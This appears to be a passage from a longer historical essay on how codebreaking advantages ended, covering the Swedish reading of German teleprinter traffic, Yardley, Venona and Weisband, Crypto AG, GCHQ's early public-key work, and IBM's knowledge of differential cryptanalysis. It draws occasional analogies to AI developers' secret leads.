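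*What happened later?*, a chapter of a history by Ulfving and Weierud, describes two leaks about Swedish codebreaking. From August 1941, the courier Allan Nyblad photographed decrypts for the Soviet Union on his way to the Defence Staff building. The Swedes exposed him in January 1942, and the Germans apparently learned nothing from this leak. The damaging leak came from Finland, whose officers knew about the codebreaking because Swedish colleagues had talked freely. When the Germans accused the Finns of gossiping, the Finns defended themselves by saying that Sweden was reading German teleprinter traffic. This probably happened a few days before 17 June 1942, when an alert went out on the German networks.

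Germany now knew far more than Japan had learned from the German warning of 1941, yet it took eleven months to stop the Swedes from reading its messages. A new version of the machine, which appeared on 21 July, combined the outputs of two wheels, so its sequences took much longer to repeat. For example, wheels of 71 and 73 positions repeat together only after 71 × 73 = 5,183 letters. But the Germans had kept the old machine's wheel lengths and pin patterns, and the Swedes recognised them and broke the new version.

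In October the Germans told operators to begin each message with a random word, which would move the stereotyped openings that codebreakers used as cribs. Many operators copied the example in their instructions, which was probably SONNENSCHEIN (sunshine). The Germans had more success with a simpler measure, moving their Norwegian and Finnish traffic to cables that did not cross Sweden.

Swedish output peaked in November 1942, five months after the alert, when the codebreakers delivered more than 10,500 messages, according to NSA's *The Breaking of Geheimschreiber*. Volume is a poor measure of what Sweden was still learning, because it had lost the lines to the commands in Oslo and northern Finland, though it could still read the traffic of the German embassy in Stockholm. In May 1943, new keying procedures made the remaining traffic almost unreadable. The Swedes never broke the later models.

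### Yardley's book

Japan learned of one American codebreaking success from a bestselling book. In 1921, during the Washington naval conference, a small American bureau under Herbert Yardley read a telegram from Tokyo authorising Japan's delegates to accept 60% of the American tonnage in large warships, although they were demanding 70%. The Americans held out and got the lower figure. The State Department stopped funding the bureau in 1929, and Yardley, out of work in the Depression, revealed the success in *The American Black Chamber*, published on 1 June 1931.

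Japan reacted quickly to Yardley's book, according to NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. In August the Japanese Foreign Ministry's communications department asked to buy 138 copies to warn its embassies and legations. In October the US Navy reported that the naval systems it had been reading had "undergone a complete change" and that rebuilding its knowledge would take its whole staff at least two years.

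Yardley's biographer Kahn argues that Japan would have changed its codes even without the book, although the timing makes the book look responsible, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor*. Japan had already tried a cipher machine at the London naval conference in early 1930. According to an NSA account, Japanese engineers developed the 1931 model by taking apart obsolete machines bought from the Swedish manufacturer Boris Hagelin. They could hardly have done all of that between June and October.

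Japan changed its diplomatic encryption more slowly. In 1931 the US Navy was able to give the Army all the Japanese diplomatic keys recovered since the bureau closed, and a new machine system did not appear until the winter of 1935–36, according to Station HYPO (2025). The book probably strengthened the case for cipher machines that Japan was already developing.

The Japanese government may also have known about the codebreaking before the public did. A Foreign Ministry memorandum records a $7,000 payment to Yardley for decrypts and methods, apparently in 1930. According to the NSA article, the sale probably happened, but *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023) finds no solid evidence for it.

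The Americans recovered after the Army began work in 1936 on Red, the new diplomatic machine, and solved it fairly quickly. Frank Rowlett, who helped to break it, thought the book "helped us a lot more than it hurt us", because it pushed Japan into using machines early enough for the Americans to master them before the war. He was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1931 could count on solving the machines.

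### The ways a break ends

The cases suggest five ways for a codebreaking advantage to end:

- Routine changes. The target replaces keys, tables or codebooks because they wear out with use, as the German navy did with its weather codebook.
- Precautionary upgrades. The target adopts a better cipher without having evidence of a break. Japan began replacing Red with Purple in 1939, two years before the German warning, and the Americans needed about nineteen months to read the new machine. M4 nearly belongs here too, since Dönitz was uneasy but had just heard that Enigma was safe.
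- Upgrades after suspicion. The Allies replaced Naval Cypher No. 3 when they found its contents in German messages.
- Capture or betrayal. Finland gave Sweden away. In North Africa, British troops captured the worksheets of a German intercept unit, saw what it had been reading and changed their ciphers, according to Flicke.
- Public disclosure. Yardley's book is the obvious example, though its effect is disputed.

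Capture, betrayal and disclosure usually end a break by giving the target a reason to upgrade its ciphers. But a target can also end a break it has never noticed, through routine changes or precautionary upgrades. These matter most to the argument from codebreaking, which relies on targets failing to notice a break. Cover stories and small distribution lists could keep Dönitz from learning about Ultra, but they could not stop him from issuing a new codebook. An NSA history reports that German success against Britain's main naval ciphers peaked in 1940 and again in 1942, and attributes each decline to British improvements in cipher security.

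The risk accumulates even when codebreakers are very good at recovering. Suppose that a target changes something important every month, and that each time the codebreakers have a 95% chance of getting back in. The chance that they survive a year of changes is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

and over two years it falls to about 29%. The figures are invented, and real changes were neither so regular nor so independent, but secrecy would not improve these odds at all.

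The closest AI equivalent of a key change is a rival improving its own methods for ordinary commercial reasons and catching up without ever learning that it was behind. The comparison is inexact because a developer with a better training method does not need its rival to keep using the same system.

Codebreakers who lost access usually regained it because the target had kept part of the old system, such as the teleprinter's wheel patterns or the U-boats' three-rotor setting. Replacing everything at once could have kept them out for much longer, but it was expensive, and a target that suspected nothing had little reason to do so.

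## Soviet ciphers and Crypto AG in the Cold War

Britain was reading Soviet diplomatic telegrams in 1927, until its ministers quoted them in public. On 12 May, police searched the London offices of ARCOS, a Soviet trading company, for a stolen military document but did not find it. The government still wanted to break off relations with Moscow and needed better evidence of Soviet subversion, so on 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted intercepted telegrams in the House of Commons. An official paper then printed some of them, including one sent as recently as 18 May.

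The Soviet envoy in London denied that he or his staff had sent or received any such telegrams, according to a newspaper report of 27 May on Papers Past. His government changed its ciphers anyway, and the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls publishing the telegrams "counter-productive" for that reason. The British had shown Moscow that they could read the cipher it was using that month, whereas the Japanese telegrams in Yardley's book were ten years old.

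Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers switched to one-time pads, the only kind of cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules. Moscow protected some other messages less well, and from 1930 to 1937 Britain read those of the Comintern, the Soviet-controlled body that directed foreign Communist parties. But the pads kept Soviet diplomatic traffic secure until the Soviet Union broke the rules for using them.

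### Pads printed twice

Venona was the last of several code names for the American effort to read Soviet diplomatic and espionage telegrams. The effort began on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre, when Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher only weeks earlier, started sorting telegrams that the army had been collecting since 1939. Soviet clerks encoded messages with a codebook and then added a key, as Japanese clerks did with JN-25, but they took the key from one-time pads.

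The factory that made the pads had produced some pages twice. The most likely reason, according to *Venona* (Hatch, 2022), was the pressure of war as German armies approached Moscow. The duplicates went into different pads, so the clerks who used them did not know that anyone else had the same page.

With made-up numbers, suppose that the key group 60357 is on two copies of a page. A clerk in Washington adds it to the code number 31840 and sends 91197, and a clerk in Portland, Oregon, adds it to 75226 and sends 35573. The arithmetic is the same as for JN-25, without carrying or borrowing, so subtracting one message from the other cancels the key:

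$$91197 \ominus 35573 = 66624 = 31840 \ominus 75226$$

The analyst can then start guessing. If the Washington message opens with a stock phrase whose code number is 31840, then the Portland message must contain

$$31840 \ominus 66624 = 75226$$

The guess is probably right if 75226 is familiar from other messages. If one possible number in ten stood for a word or phrase, a wrong guess would give a valid number 10% of the time. Four wrong guesses in a row would all give valid numbers only once in 10,000 tries.

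Before doing any of this, the analysts had to find two messages that shared a page. In October 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, who had studied Assyrian texts at the University of Chicago before the war, and his colleagues used IBM machines to compare the beginnings and ends of 10,000 Soviet trade messages. That many messages make

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

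pairs. In simplified form, the search works because two messages that open with the same phrase under the same key also open with the same ciphertext. Two unrelated messages agree in one five-digit group about once in 100,000 times, which would give 500 accidental matches. They agree in two particular groups only once in ten billion times, so even a single match of that length would almost certainly mean a shared page.

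The machines found seven long matches, and other analysts soon discovered that many neighbouring messages matched too. The search succeeded partly by luck, because most of the 10,000 messages dated from 1942 and early 1943. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, thought that the same search on traffic from the following twelve months would have found nothing, according to an internal history of Venona that NSA (1995) wrote for readers with security clearances.

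The analysts never had more than two messages enciphered with the same page of additives, while the Japanese navy reused its additives much more often. They also had to reconstruct a codebook that none of them had seen. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) attributes the breakthroughs purely to "sweat-of-the-brow analysis", with no help from captured codebooks until 1953. The internal history slightly qualifies this. In the summer of 1943, Arlington Hall read Japanese telegrams describing what Tokyo's codebreakers had learned about Soviet consular codes, including how to find the starting point in a table of additives. These were only hints about related systems, and the Americans still had to find the duplicate pages themselves. Venona is therefore better evidence than Enigma that a codebreaking advance can be mainly intellectual, but it also depended on a serious Soviet mistake.

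### Reading messages years late

By the time the programme ended in 1980, the Americans and British had translated about 3,000 messages, many of them only in part. They could read 49% of the telegrams that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent from its New York office to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They could read 1.5% of the Washington office's telegrams from 1945.

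Missing intercepts made this worse, because solving a reused page required both messages encrypted with it. An agency that has 60% of the traffic has both messages in only 36% of the pairs ($0.6 \times 0.6$). Almost all the usable KGB messages between London and Moscow came from September 1945, when a British radio service happened to be recording them. It is unclear whether Britain had failed to collect the earlier wartime traffic or had thrown it away because it believed nobody could break one-time pads.

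Every solution came too late to affect the events the messages described. On 20 December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner solved part of a KGB telegram from December 1944 that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. The messages used cover names, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then tried to match to people. In the summer of 1949 it identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs from messages sent in 1944. Another agent was called ANTENNA and later LIBERAL, and a telegram gave his wife's name as Ethel. In June 1950 the FBI concluded that he was probably Julius Rosenberg.

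Venona was therefore very useful for finding spies but much less so for learning what Moscow would do next. The codebreakers spent 37 years on a fixed stock of old telegrams, which became less valuable as the agents retired or died.

### Spies inside the codebreaking agencies

The Soviet Union learned about several Western codebreaking successes from its agents. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park, gave away the Ultra secret to Moscow, but Germany, the target, did not learn of it. As Britain's ally, the Soviet Union had good reason to keep quiet about Ultra during the war.

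Moscow also had early hints that the Americans were attacking its own ciphers. Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier who went to the FBI in 1945, reported that the KGB had learned something about this work in 1944. Late that year William Weisband, a Russian-speaking army officer, arrived at Arlington Hall and soon joined the section that worked on Soviet ciphers. He had not had the usual security check, but Colonel Harold Hayes, who ran operations there, vouched for him.

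Weisband's colleagues remembered him as a friendly man who sold jewellery from a chamois bag and wandered around the office. One called him a "floorwalker" who did nothing. He asked the section head's secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk. After briefings on which Soviet systems had been broken, he questioned the speaker about how the solutions worked. In December 1946, he was looking over Gardner's shoulder as Gardner filled in the names of the atomic scientists.

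The FBI found out about Weisband's espionage in April 1950, when an aircraft worker named Jones York confessed to selling secrets in Los Angeles before and during the war. York said one of his Soviet contacts, who turned out to be Weisband, had introduced himself with the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. The evidence for what Weisband did after 1942 is circumstantial. He never confessed, and the strongest later testimony, from a KGB defector in 1962, matched him so closely that the NSA historians wondered whether it was "too perfect".

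The codebreakers may have had a message about Weisband in their files all along. In June 1943 the KGB's New York office reported that an agent called ZVENO had just finished an Italian course at a place in Virginia whose name ended in "-INGTON" and would soon leave for Britain. The password for meeting him began "Hullo, Bill". Weisband was at Arlington Hall that month and landed in Britain at the end of July. The best translation of this telegram dates from 1979, and nobody connected it with Weisband until the research for the internal history. The internal history describes the match only as possible, although the later public history treats it as established.

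Kim Philby's access is much better documented. He came to Washington in October 1949 as MI6's liaison officer while also working for the KGB, and he regularly received summaries of the translations. Some of the London messages from September 1945 concerned his urgent report that a Soviet cipher clerk had defected in Canada, so Philby could follow the codebreakers' progress on telegrams that might expose him.

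### Black Friday

Venona used old messages, but after the war the Americans and British were also breaking current Soviet ciphers. *The Korean War* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) describes a remarkably complete picture of Soviet security, built from the messages of the armed forces, the police and industry. During 1948 these systems became unreadable one after another, a loss that American codebreakers came to call Black Friday.

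The name is misleading. Hatch and Benson write that the losses took several months and that none came at the end of a week. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003) gives the common version, in which the Soviet Union changed everything on Friday, 29 October 1948. The internal history uses the same name for a change in diplomatic ciphers on Tuesday, 20 December 1949. A series of changes over several months is harder to explain as a reaction to one tip-off, and easier to mistake for a planned improvement in security.

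Frank Rowlett, who had led the attack on Purple, recalled in 1965 that an American inquiry began as soon as the traffic disappeared. It concluded that Soviet security staff had noticed the weaknesses in their own ciphers. A US Navy study from October 1948 also found no clear evidence of a leak. It examined a Soviet order from that August to send enciphered messages by landline wherever possible, and concluded that the changes were reasonable security measures. Even so, Rowlett and some senior officers thought a spy was probably responsible.

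Like Dönitz's staff in 1943, the codebreakers now had a series of setbacks, an innocent explanation that fitted most of them, and no proof of the alternative. They took some precautions, such as dividing the Russian section into compartments, partly because they feared a spy. But Weisband stayed for another year and a half, and by December 1948 he was deputy head of a unit of about 55 people that searched unencrypted Russian messages.

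It is still uncertain how much of Black Friday Weisband caused. *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* (topsecretumbra) calls his case the most damaging penetration American intelligence has suffered, and *William Weisband* (Gonzalez, 2020) counts 1948 as a significant Soviet coup. The more cautious internal history leaves little doubt that he contributed to the losses, because he had access to every system that disappeared, but it could not attribute any single change to him with certainty. It would have been sensible for the Soviets to improve their ciphers in 1948 even without a spy at Arlington Hall.

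The Americans could still read the messages that Soviet organisations did not encipher. An NSA study of this traffic quotes Oliver Kirby, who had headed the Russian section, as later calling plain language "the greatest, continuous thing that we ever invented". Weisband knew about that work too. A country as large as the Soviet Union perhaps found it too expensive to encipher every routine message, even if it knew that somebody was reading them.

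### Why the warning came too late

The Soviet Union could replace the ciphers it was using in 1948, but it could do nothing to make the wartime telegrams already in the files at Arlington Hall harder to solve, including those that shared a page of key. Philby told his controllers which agents were in danger, so that they could warn those agents. He had arrived too late to save Fuchs, who was arrested early in 1950. In May 1951, when the codebreakers were about to identify the British diplomat Donald Maclean, Philby had him tipped off, and Maclean fled with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent.

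This makes Venona different from the codebreaking of the Second World War. Bletchley Park needed Germany to keep using Enigma, and a well-informed spy in Britain could have ended its work within weeks. Venona could continue even if the Soviets discovered it, because they had already made the mistake it relied on.

The United States kept Venona secret long after the Soviets had learned of it. The CIA received no official briefing until 1953, two years after Philby had lost his access. Weisband was convicted only of contempt of court, for disobeying a grand jury, and served a year. Kirby recalled that the codebreaking agency was content with this because it did not want the case made public. An espionage trial would have meant explaining what Weisband had betrayed, the same problem the US Navy had faced with the *Chicago Tribune* in 1942.

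*Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) recounts that the director of central intelligence released the first translations to the public in July 1995. That release covered 49 messages, mostly about atomic espionage, and the CIA later put the total published at some 2,900. Counting from 1943, the United States had hidden its codebreaking success from its own citizens for 52 years, but from the Soviet Union for only a few years at most. The date a government declassifies a secret is therefore poor evidence of how long its rivals were unaware of it.

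### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the cipher-machine maker Boris Hagelin. DW reports that their representatives signed the agreement in Munich, and Crypto Museum dates the purchase to 12 June. The Americans already had a "gentleman's agreement" with Hagelin that kept good machines away from certain countries. As owners, the two agencies could decide how the machines worked, which let them read other countries' messages without waiting for mistakes.

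Crypto AG sold secure machines to some governments and weakened ones to others. According to an article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, the secure ones allegedly went to American and German allies. The article lists more than 120 customer countries, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, lists over sixty. The CIA and the BND owned the company through shares that carried no owner's name, which hid their ownership even from nearly all of its employees.

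A small calculation shows how a machine can be weak without looking weak. Say that it advertises $2^{80}$ keys, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. At a million keys a second, trying them all would take 38 billion years. The designer, however, has arranged the mechanism so that anyone who knows a certain mathematical relationship needs to try only $2^{40}$ of them:

$$\frac{2^{40}}{10^6} \approx 1.1 \text{ million seconds} \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

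A faster computer would bring this down to minutes. The buyer could count the keys and check that the output looked random without noticing anything wrong. These numbers are invented, but the principle is the same as with Enigma, whose users also trusted a large keyspace. At Crypto AG, though, the seller had built in the shortcut.

Reading Crypto AG's customers' messages depended on covert access, gained through money, secret ownership and control of a supplier, rather than on an intellectual breakthrough, though designing a flaw that a competent buyer will miss takes skill. The case does not support the idea that a few clever people could discover something their rivals had missed. It is better evidence about how long a target will tolerate an advantage it has reason to suspect.

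### Suspicious customers

Customers had their first very public reason for suspicion in 1986. On 14 April President Ronald Reagan announced air strikes on Libya, nine days after a bomb exploded in a West Berlin nightclub. He told television viewers that Tripoli had sent orders for an attack to its mission in East Berlin on 25 March, and that the mission had reported success afterwards. Libya and Iran both used Crypto AG machines. Like Baldwin in 1927, Reagan had revealed the contents of a rival's messages to justify his government's actions.

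In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Buehler did not know who owned the company. Crypto AG paid about a million dollars for his release and then dismissed him. He then took his suspicions to journalists. The *Baltimore Sun* in 1995 and *Der Spiegel* in 1996 published detailed allegations that the company's machines were rigged. Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History”* (2020) quotes a 1998 magazine article alleging that intelligence agencies were reading the customers' traffic.

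The company nevertheless kept selling machines. Many of its customers could not afford to design their own ciphers or to employ the mathematicians who might have found the flaw. A government that distrusted both Washington and Moscow could also easily believe that neutral Switzerland was the safest place to buy them. The people inside Crypto AG who knew the truth were good at calming worried buyers. If a buyer still doubted its machine, the company could sell it a newer model whose messages Crypto AG's owners could also read.

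The rumours were of limited use to buyers. Some of the machines were sound, so a government that believed the newspaper reports could still hope that its own were secure. Changing to another foreign supplier would have helped only if that supplier was less likely to be working for an intelligence service, and few buyers could judge that.

Moscow's response in 1927 shows how much a target's alternatives matter. Both the Soviet Union and the customers of Crypto AG heard a foreign leader describe secret messages. The Soviet Union had its own cipher service and could change to a different kind of system, while many of the customers could only choose from a catalogue. A country that relies on a foreign company for its AI systems might be in a similar position to those customers if another government secretly controlled the company. That danger would be different from a rival quietly finding a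 better algorithm.

### The disclosure of 2020

The BND left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA was the sole owner from 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum. The CIA sold off the business in 2018. In February 2020 the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television revealed the ownership, using internal CIA and BND histories. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, Schneier (2020) called this "not new news". Earlier reports had covered the rigged machines, but they had not established that the intelligence services owned the whole company.

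An official inquiry confirmed the main point of the story in November 2020, when the Swiss parliament announced that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were hiding behind Crypto AG (The Local, 2020). Intel Today had earlier questioned whether the CIA history was genuine, noting that the journalists had refused to show the document to other media, that the title was in odd English, and that one published sentence confused "ensure" with "insure". These are weak grounds for calling the story false. Claims about how much the CIA and BND read, and how valuable it was, still depend heavily on the agencies' own accounts, which were written by people with an obvious interest in calling the operation a triumph.

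Those accounts also raised awkward questions about what Washington knew. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) notes that the South American dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, used Crypto AG devices without knowing who owned the company. If the Americans were reading the dictatorships' messages, they may have learned about killings and disappearances in real time. Any intervention or public protest based on the decrypts would have risked exposing the source.

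The intelligence service of neutral Switzerland discovered the operation and could have warned dozens of countries, but for 26 years it chose to keep the secret and share in the results. It benefited from the eavesdropping, including during a hostage crisis in Libya, according to Swissinfo. It did not tell the Swiss government until late 2019, and the parliamentary committee that investigated, GPDel (2020), criticised it for playing down the affair even then.

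## Mathematics that secret agencies found first

Researchers working in secret found two of the most important ideas in modern cryptography years before anyone published them. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never shared a secret exchange messages safely, and differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack many modern ciphers. Neither discovery needed a stolen codebook, a spy or a large plant. Outsiders later found both without any leak, so we can measure fairly cleanly the lead time, which is how long it takes before somebody else finds, discloses or defeats a secret discovery.

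### Encryption without a shared secret

In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to distribute and guard huge quantities of keys. Everyone thought that sender and receiver had to share some secret, because otherwise an eavesdropper would know as much as the receiver. James Ellis of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the successor to Bletchley Park, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Under the report's proposal, the person receiving a telephone call would add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the receiver would need no key from the caller.

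Ellis was in bed one night when he wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could. It used three large tables, which could all be public. The receiver looks up a random secret number in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The receiver then looks up this reply together with the secret number in the third table to recover the message. An eavesdropper would have to work backwards through the first table to find the secret number, which is hopeless if the table is large and random enough.

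Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed a formula that behaved like them. Ellis circulated his proof in January 1970. According to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of a way to do it, and three years of studies produced nothing useful.

Clifford Cocks had been at GCHQ for six weeks when his mentor described the problem to him in 1973. He worked out a method at home that night. He had studied number theory, and he says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he had not quite realised how many people had already tried.

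The method is essentially the one now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who published it later. Suppose the receiver secretly picks the primes 3 and 11, then publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$4^3 = 64 \equiv 31 \pmod{33}$$

The receiver, who knows the primes, calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looks for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, and it undoes the encryption:

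$$31^7 \equiv 4 \pmod{33}$$

An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31 but needs the two primes to find the 7. Anyone can factor 33, but no computer of the 1970s could have factored the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, even though multiplying them is easy. Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, uses the product itself as the exponent, which here means 33 instead of 3. With these small primes the result is the same, because $4^{33}$ also leaves a remainder of 31.

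Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found a second approach. His simplest version lets two people create a shared key in public. They agree on a base and a modulus, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6 and sends $3^6 \equiv 15$, and the other secretly picks 7 and sends $3^7 \equiv 11$. Each raises the number received to the power of their own secret number, and both get 8, since

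$$11^6 \equiv 15^7 \equiv 8 \pmod{17}$$

In his January 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson wrote that the security of his methods depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem.

### What GCHQ gained

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in a paper that circulated early in 1976. They had no working example yet, and Ellis commented that they were at the point where he had started in 1969. That November they published the same key exchange that Williamson had found in the autumn of 1974 but written up only three months before their paper appeared. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed in April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks.

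GCHQ gained very little from its lead. It seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided it was too expensive. The aim had been to save money on distributing keys, but the method would have needed special hardware and still been slow. GCHQ engineers preferred Williamson's approach but worried about authentication, since a receiver's public key is of little use if the sender cannot tell whose it is. Cocks credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper with showing Ellis how to solve this problem.

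Experimental hardware appeared around 1980 and commercial products around 1985, when the methods were already public, so the lead ended before the technology was good enough to use it. Ellis seems to have recognised how much outsiders had added. When he met Diffie in 1982, he said "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

Secrecy also suited this invention poorly, because it became most valuable when millions of strangers wanted to pay each other over the internet, which they could hardly do with a method known only to GCHQ and its allies. Cocks had not foreseen this, because very few people outside governments had a professional interest in cryptography in the 1970s.

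GCHQ acknowledged the work in December 1997, partly because Cocks was about to give a public talk on cryptography and expected awkward questions. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) reports that Ellis had died a few days before. According to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education, Diffie accepted that the British had made his discovery in parallel. GCHQ had hidden its role in the discovery for 24 years, but the RSA method itself was secret for less than four years.

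Ellis admits that the closed community did not anticipate the knapsack schemes, another family of public-key ciphers that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published in 1978, though these turned out to be weak. Cocks learned that others had rediscovered his method when he read about it in *Scientific American* over lunch. When he became GCHQ's chief mathematician, he pushed for closer links with universities because his staff could not keep up with all the relevant research.

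### An attack that IBM knew about

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. NSA had advised IBM, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

Coppersmith, who helped design DES, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher to resist it. The team called it the "T attack". After discussions with NSA, IBM withheld the design criteria because they would have revealed the technique, which worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption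 Standard* quotes IBM's Walter Tuchman as saying that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes.

DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round combines part of the block with bits of the key, then passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The attack follows the difference between two messages through these rounds. Writing $\oplus$ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, suppose two pieces of message are 1011 and 0110 and the unknown key is 1100:

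$$(1011 \oplus 1100) \oplus (0110 \oplus 1100) = 0111 \oplus 1010 = 1101$$

The two original pieces also differ by 1101, so the key has cancelled out. The codebreakers at Arlington Hall had used much the same trick when they subtracted one Soviet message from another enciphered with the same page of key.

For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. In the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. If their output differences were spread evenly over the 16 possible values, each value would occur for two pairs. Instead, only eight values occur, and one of them occurs for eight pairs. An attacker who chooses messages with the right difference can therefore predict the output difference with better than random odds. By chaining such predictions through the rounds and looking for pairs of ciphertexts that fit, the attacker can work out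 bits of the key.

The IBM team chose the S-boxes to make these chains very unlikely. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference could produce the same output difference. Changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits, and the wiring between rounds sent the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes. A small difference therefore spread quickly, so the attacker had to predict the behaviour of many S-boxes at once.

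The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that involved three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The designers had added a special rule to weaken it. With the final S-boxes, the pattern survives one of those rounds with probability 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. The best attack needs it to hold for twelve rounds, six of which involve the three S-boxes, so the number of messages required is about

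$$234^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14}$$

This agrees with Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's published estimate. The attacker would also have to get the target's own machine to encrypt all these messages, which would take five years at a million a second. Trying all $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ keys takes more steps, but the attacker can do it on their own computers. Coppersmith considered the differential attack impractical.

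Outsiders had early clues. Hellman and six colleagues examined DES in 1976 and recovered several of the design criteria by reverse engineering, but did not discover the attack that explained them. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir began work that year and had published the method by 1990. Tests then showed that DES's S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random ones would have. *Data Encryption Standard* notes that this strongly suggested IBM had known about the attack, which Coppersmith confirmed in 1994.

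Differential cryptanalysis therefore stayed secret for 14 to 16 years, much longer than RSA. It was also a more useful secret, because whoever knew the method could design stronger ciphers and secretly attack weaker ones such as FEAL. Coppersmith doesn't name any cipher that the United States broke with it, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### Linear cryptanalysis

Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, which was so new in 1994 that Coppersmith described it as unpublished, exploits a different weakness in DES. The attacker looks for a combination of message bits and ciphertext bits that agrees with some combination of key bits slightly more or less than half the time. If they agree 51% of the time, for example, the combination of message and ciphertext bits should equal 0 in about 5,100 of 10,000 messages if the key combination is 0, and in about 4,900 if it is 1. Chance usually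 moves the count by about 50, so the attacker can make a good guess. The bias in DES is far smaller, so the attacker needs far more messages.

Linear cryptanalysis needed about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and it worked with any messages whose contents the attacker knew. The IBM team had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a simple sum of input bits. Matsui's attack used combinations of output bits, and Coppersmith did not recall any rule about those. Such a rule would have made DES more resistant, so IBM's designers probably did not anticipate the attack. Public researchers apparently found linear cryptanalysis before IBM did, although IBM had been many years ahead of them on the closely related differential technique. IBM's design rules don't show whether NSA knew about linear cryptanalysis.

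### Inferring secrets from NSA's behaviour

Outsiders can sometimes guess at a hidden discovery from what an agency recommends. In 1993 NSA proposed a standard hash function, a method of reducing a file to a short fingerprint. Two years later it changed the function slightly without explanation. About a decade after that, public researchers found a fast way to make two files with the same fingerprint under the original version, later called SHA-0. NSA's change blocked this attack. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, think NSA had probably found the attack first.

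Their main subject is a more puzzling change in NSA's advice about elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key system with much shorter keys than RSA. NSA had promoted the system for two decades, but in August 2015 it advised organisations that had not yet adopted it to avoid spending much on it and to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, meaning ciphers and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. It also stopped recommending the 256-bit curve P-256 but kept the 384-bit P-384.

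One theory was that NSA had found a faster attack. On a curve with $n$ points, the best practical method known takes about $n^{1/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ for P-256. If NSA had one that took $n^{1/3}$, then a curve would need 384 bits to provide the same protection, which is exactly the size it kept:

$$\left(2^{256}\right)^{1/2} = \left(2^{384}\right)^{1/3} = 2^{128}$$

Other theories were that NSA could break RSA, that it could break the new post-quantum systems, that it was close to building a quantum computer, and that it wanted Russia and China to waste money on one.

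Koblitz and Menezes found none of these explanations convincing. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained no evidence that NSA was ahead in the relevant mathematics, and its quantum computer project belonged to a programme costing only $79.7 million. NSA also had to protect American users, and if it had found a weakness in a recommended system, Russian or Chinese mathematicians might soon find it too. Koblitz and Menezes are most sympathetic to a political explanation, that NSA may have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after a scandal. The announcement surprised even the agency's own defensive researchers.

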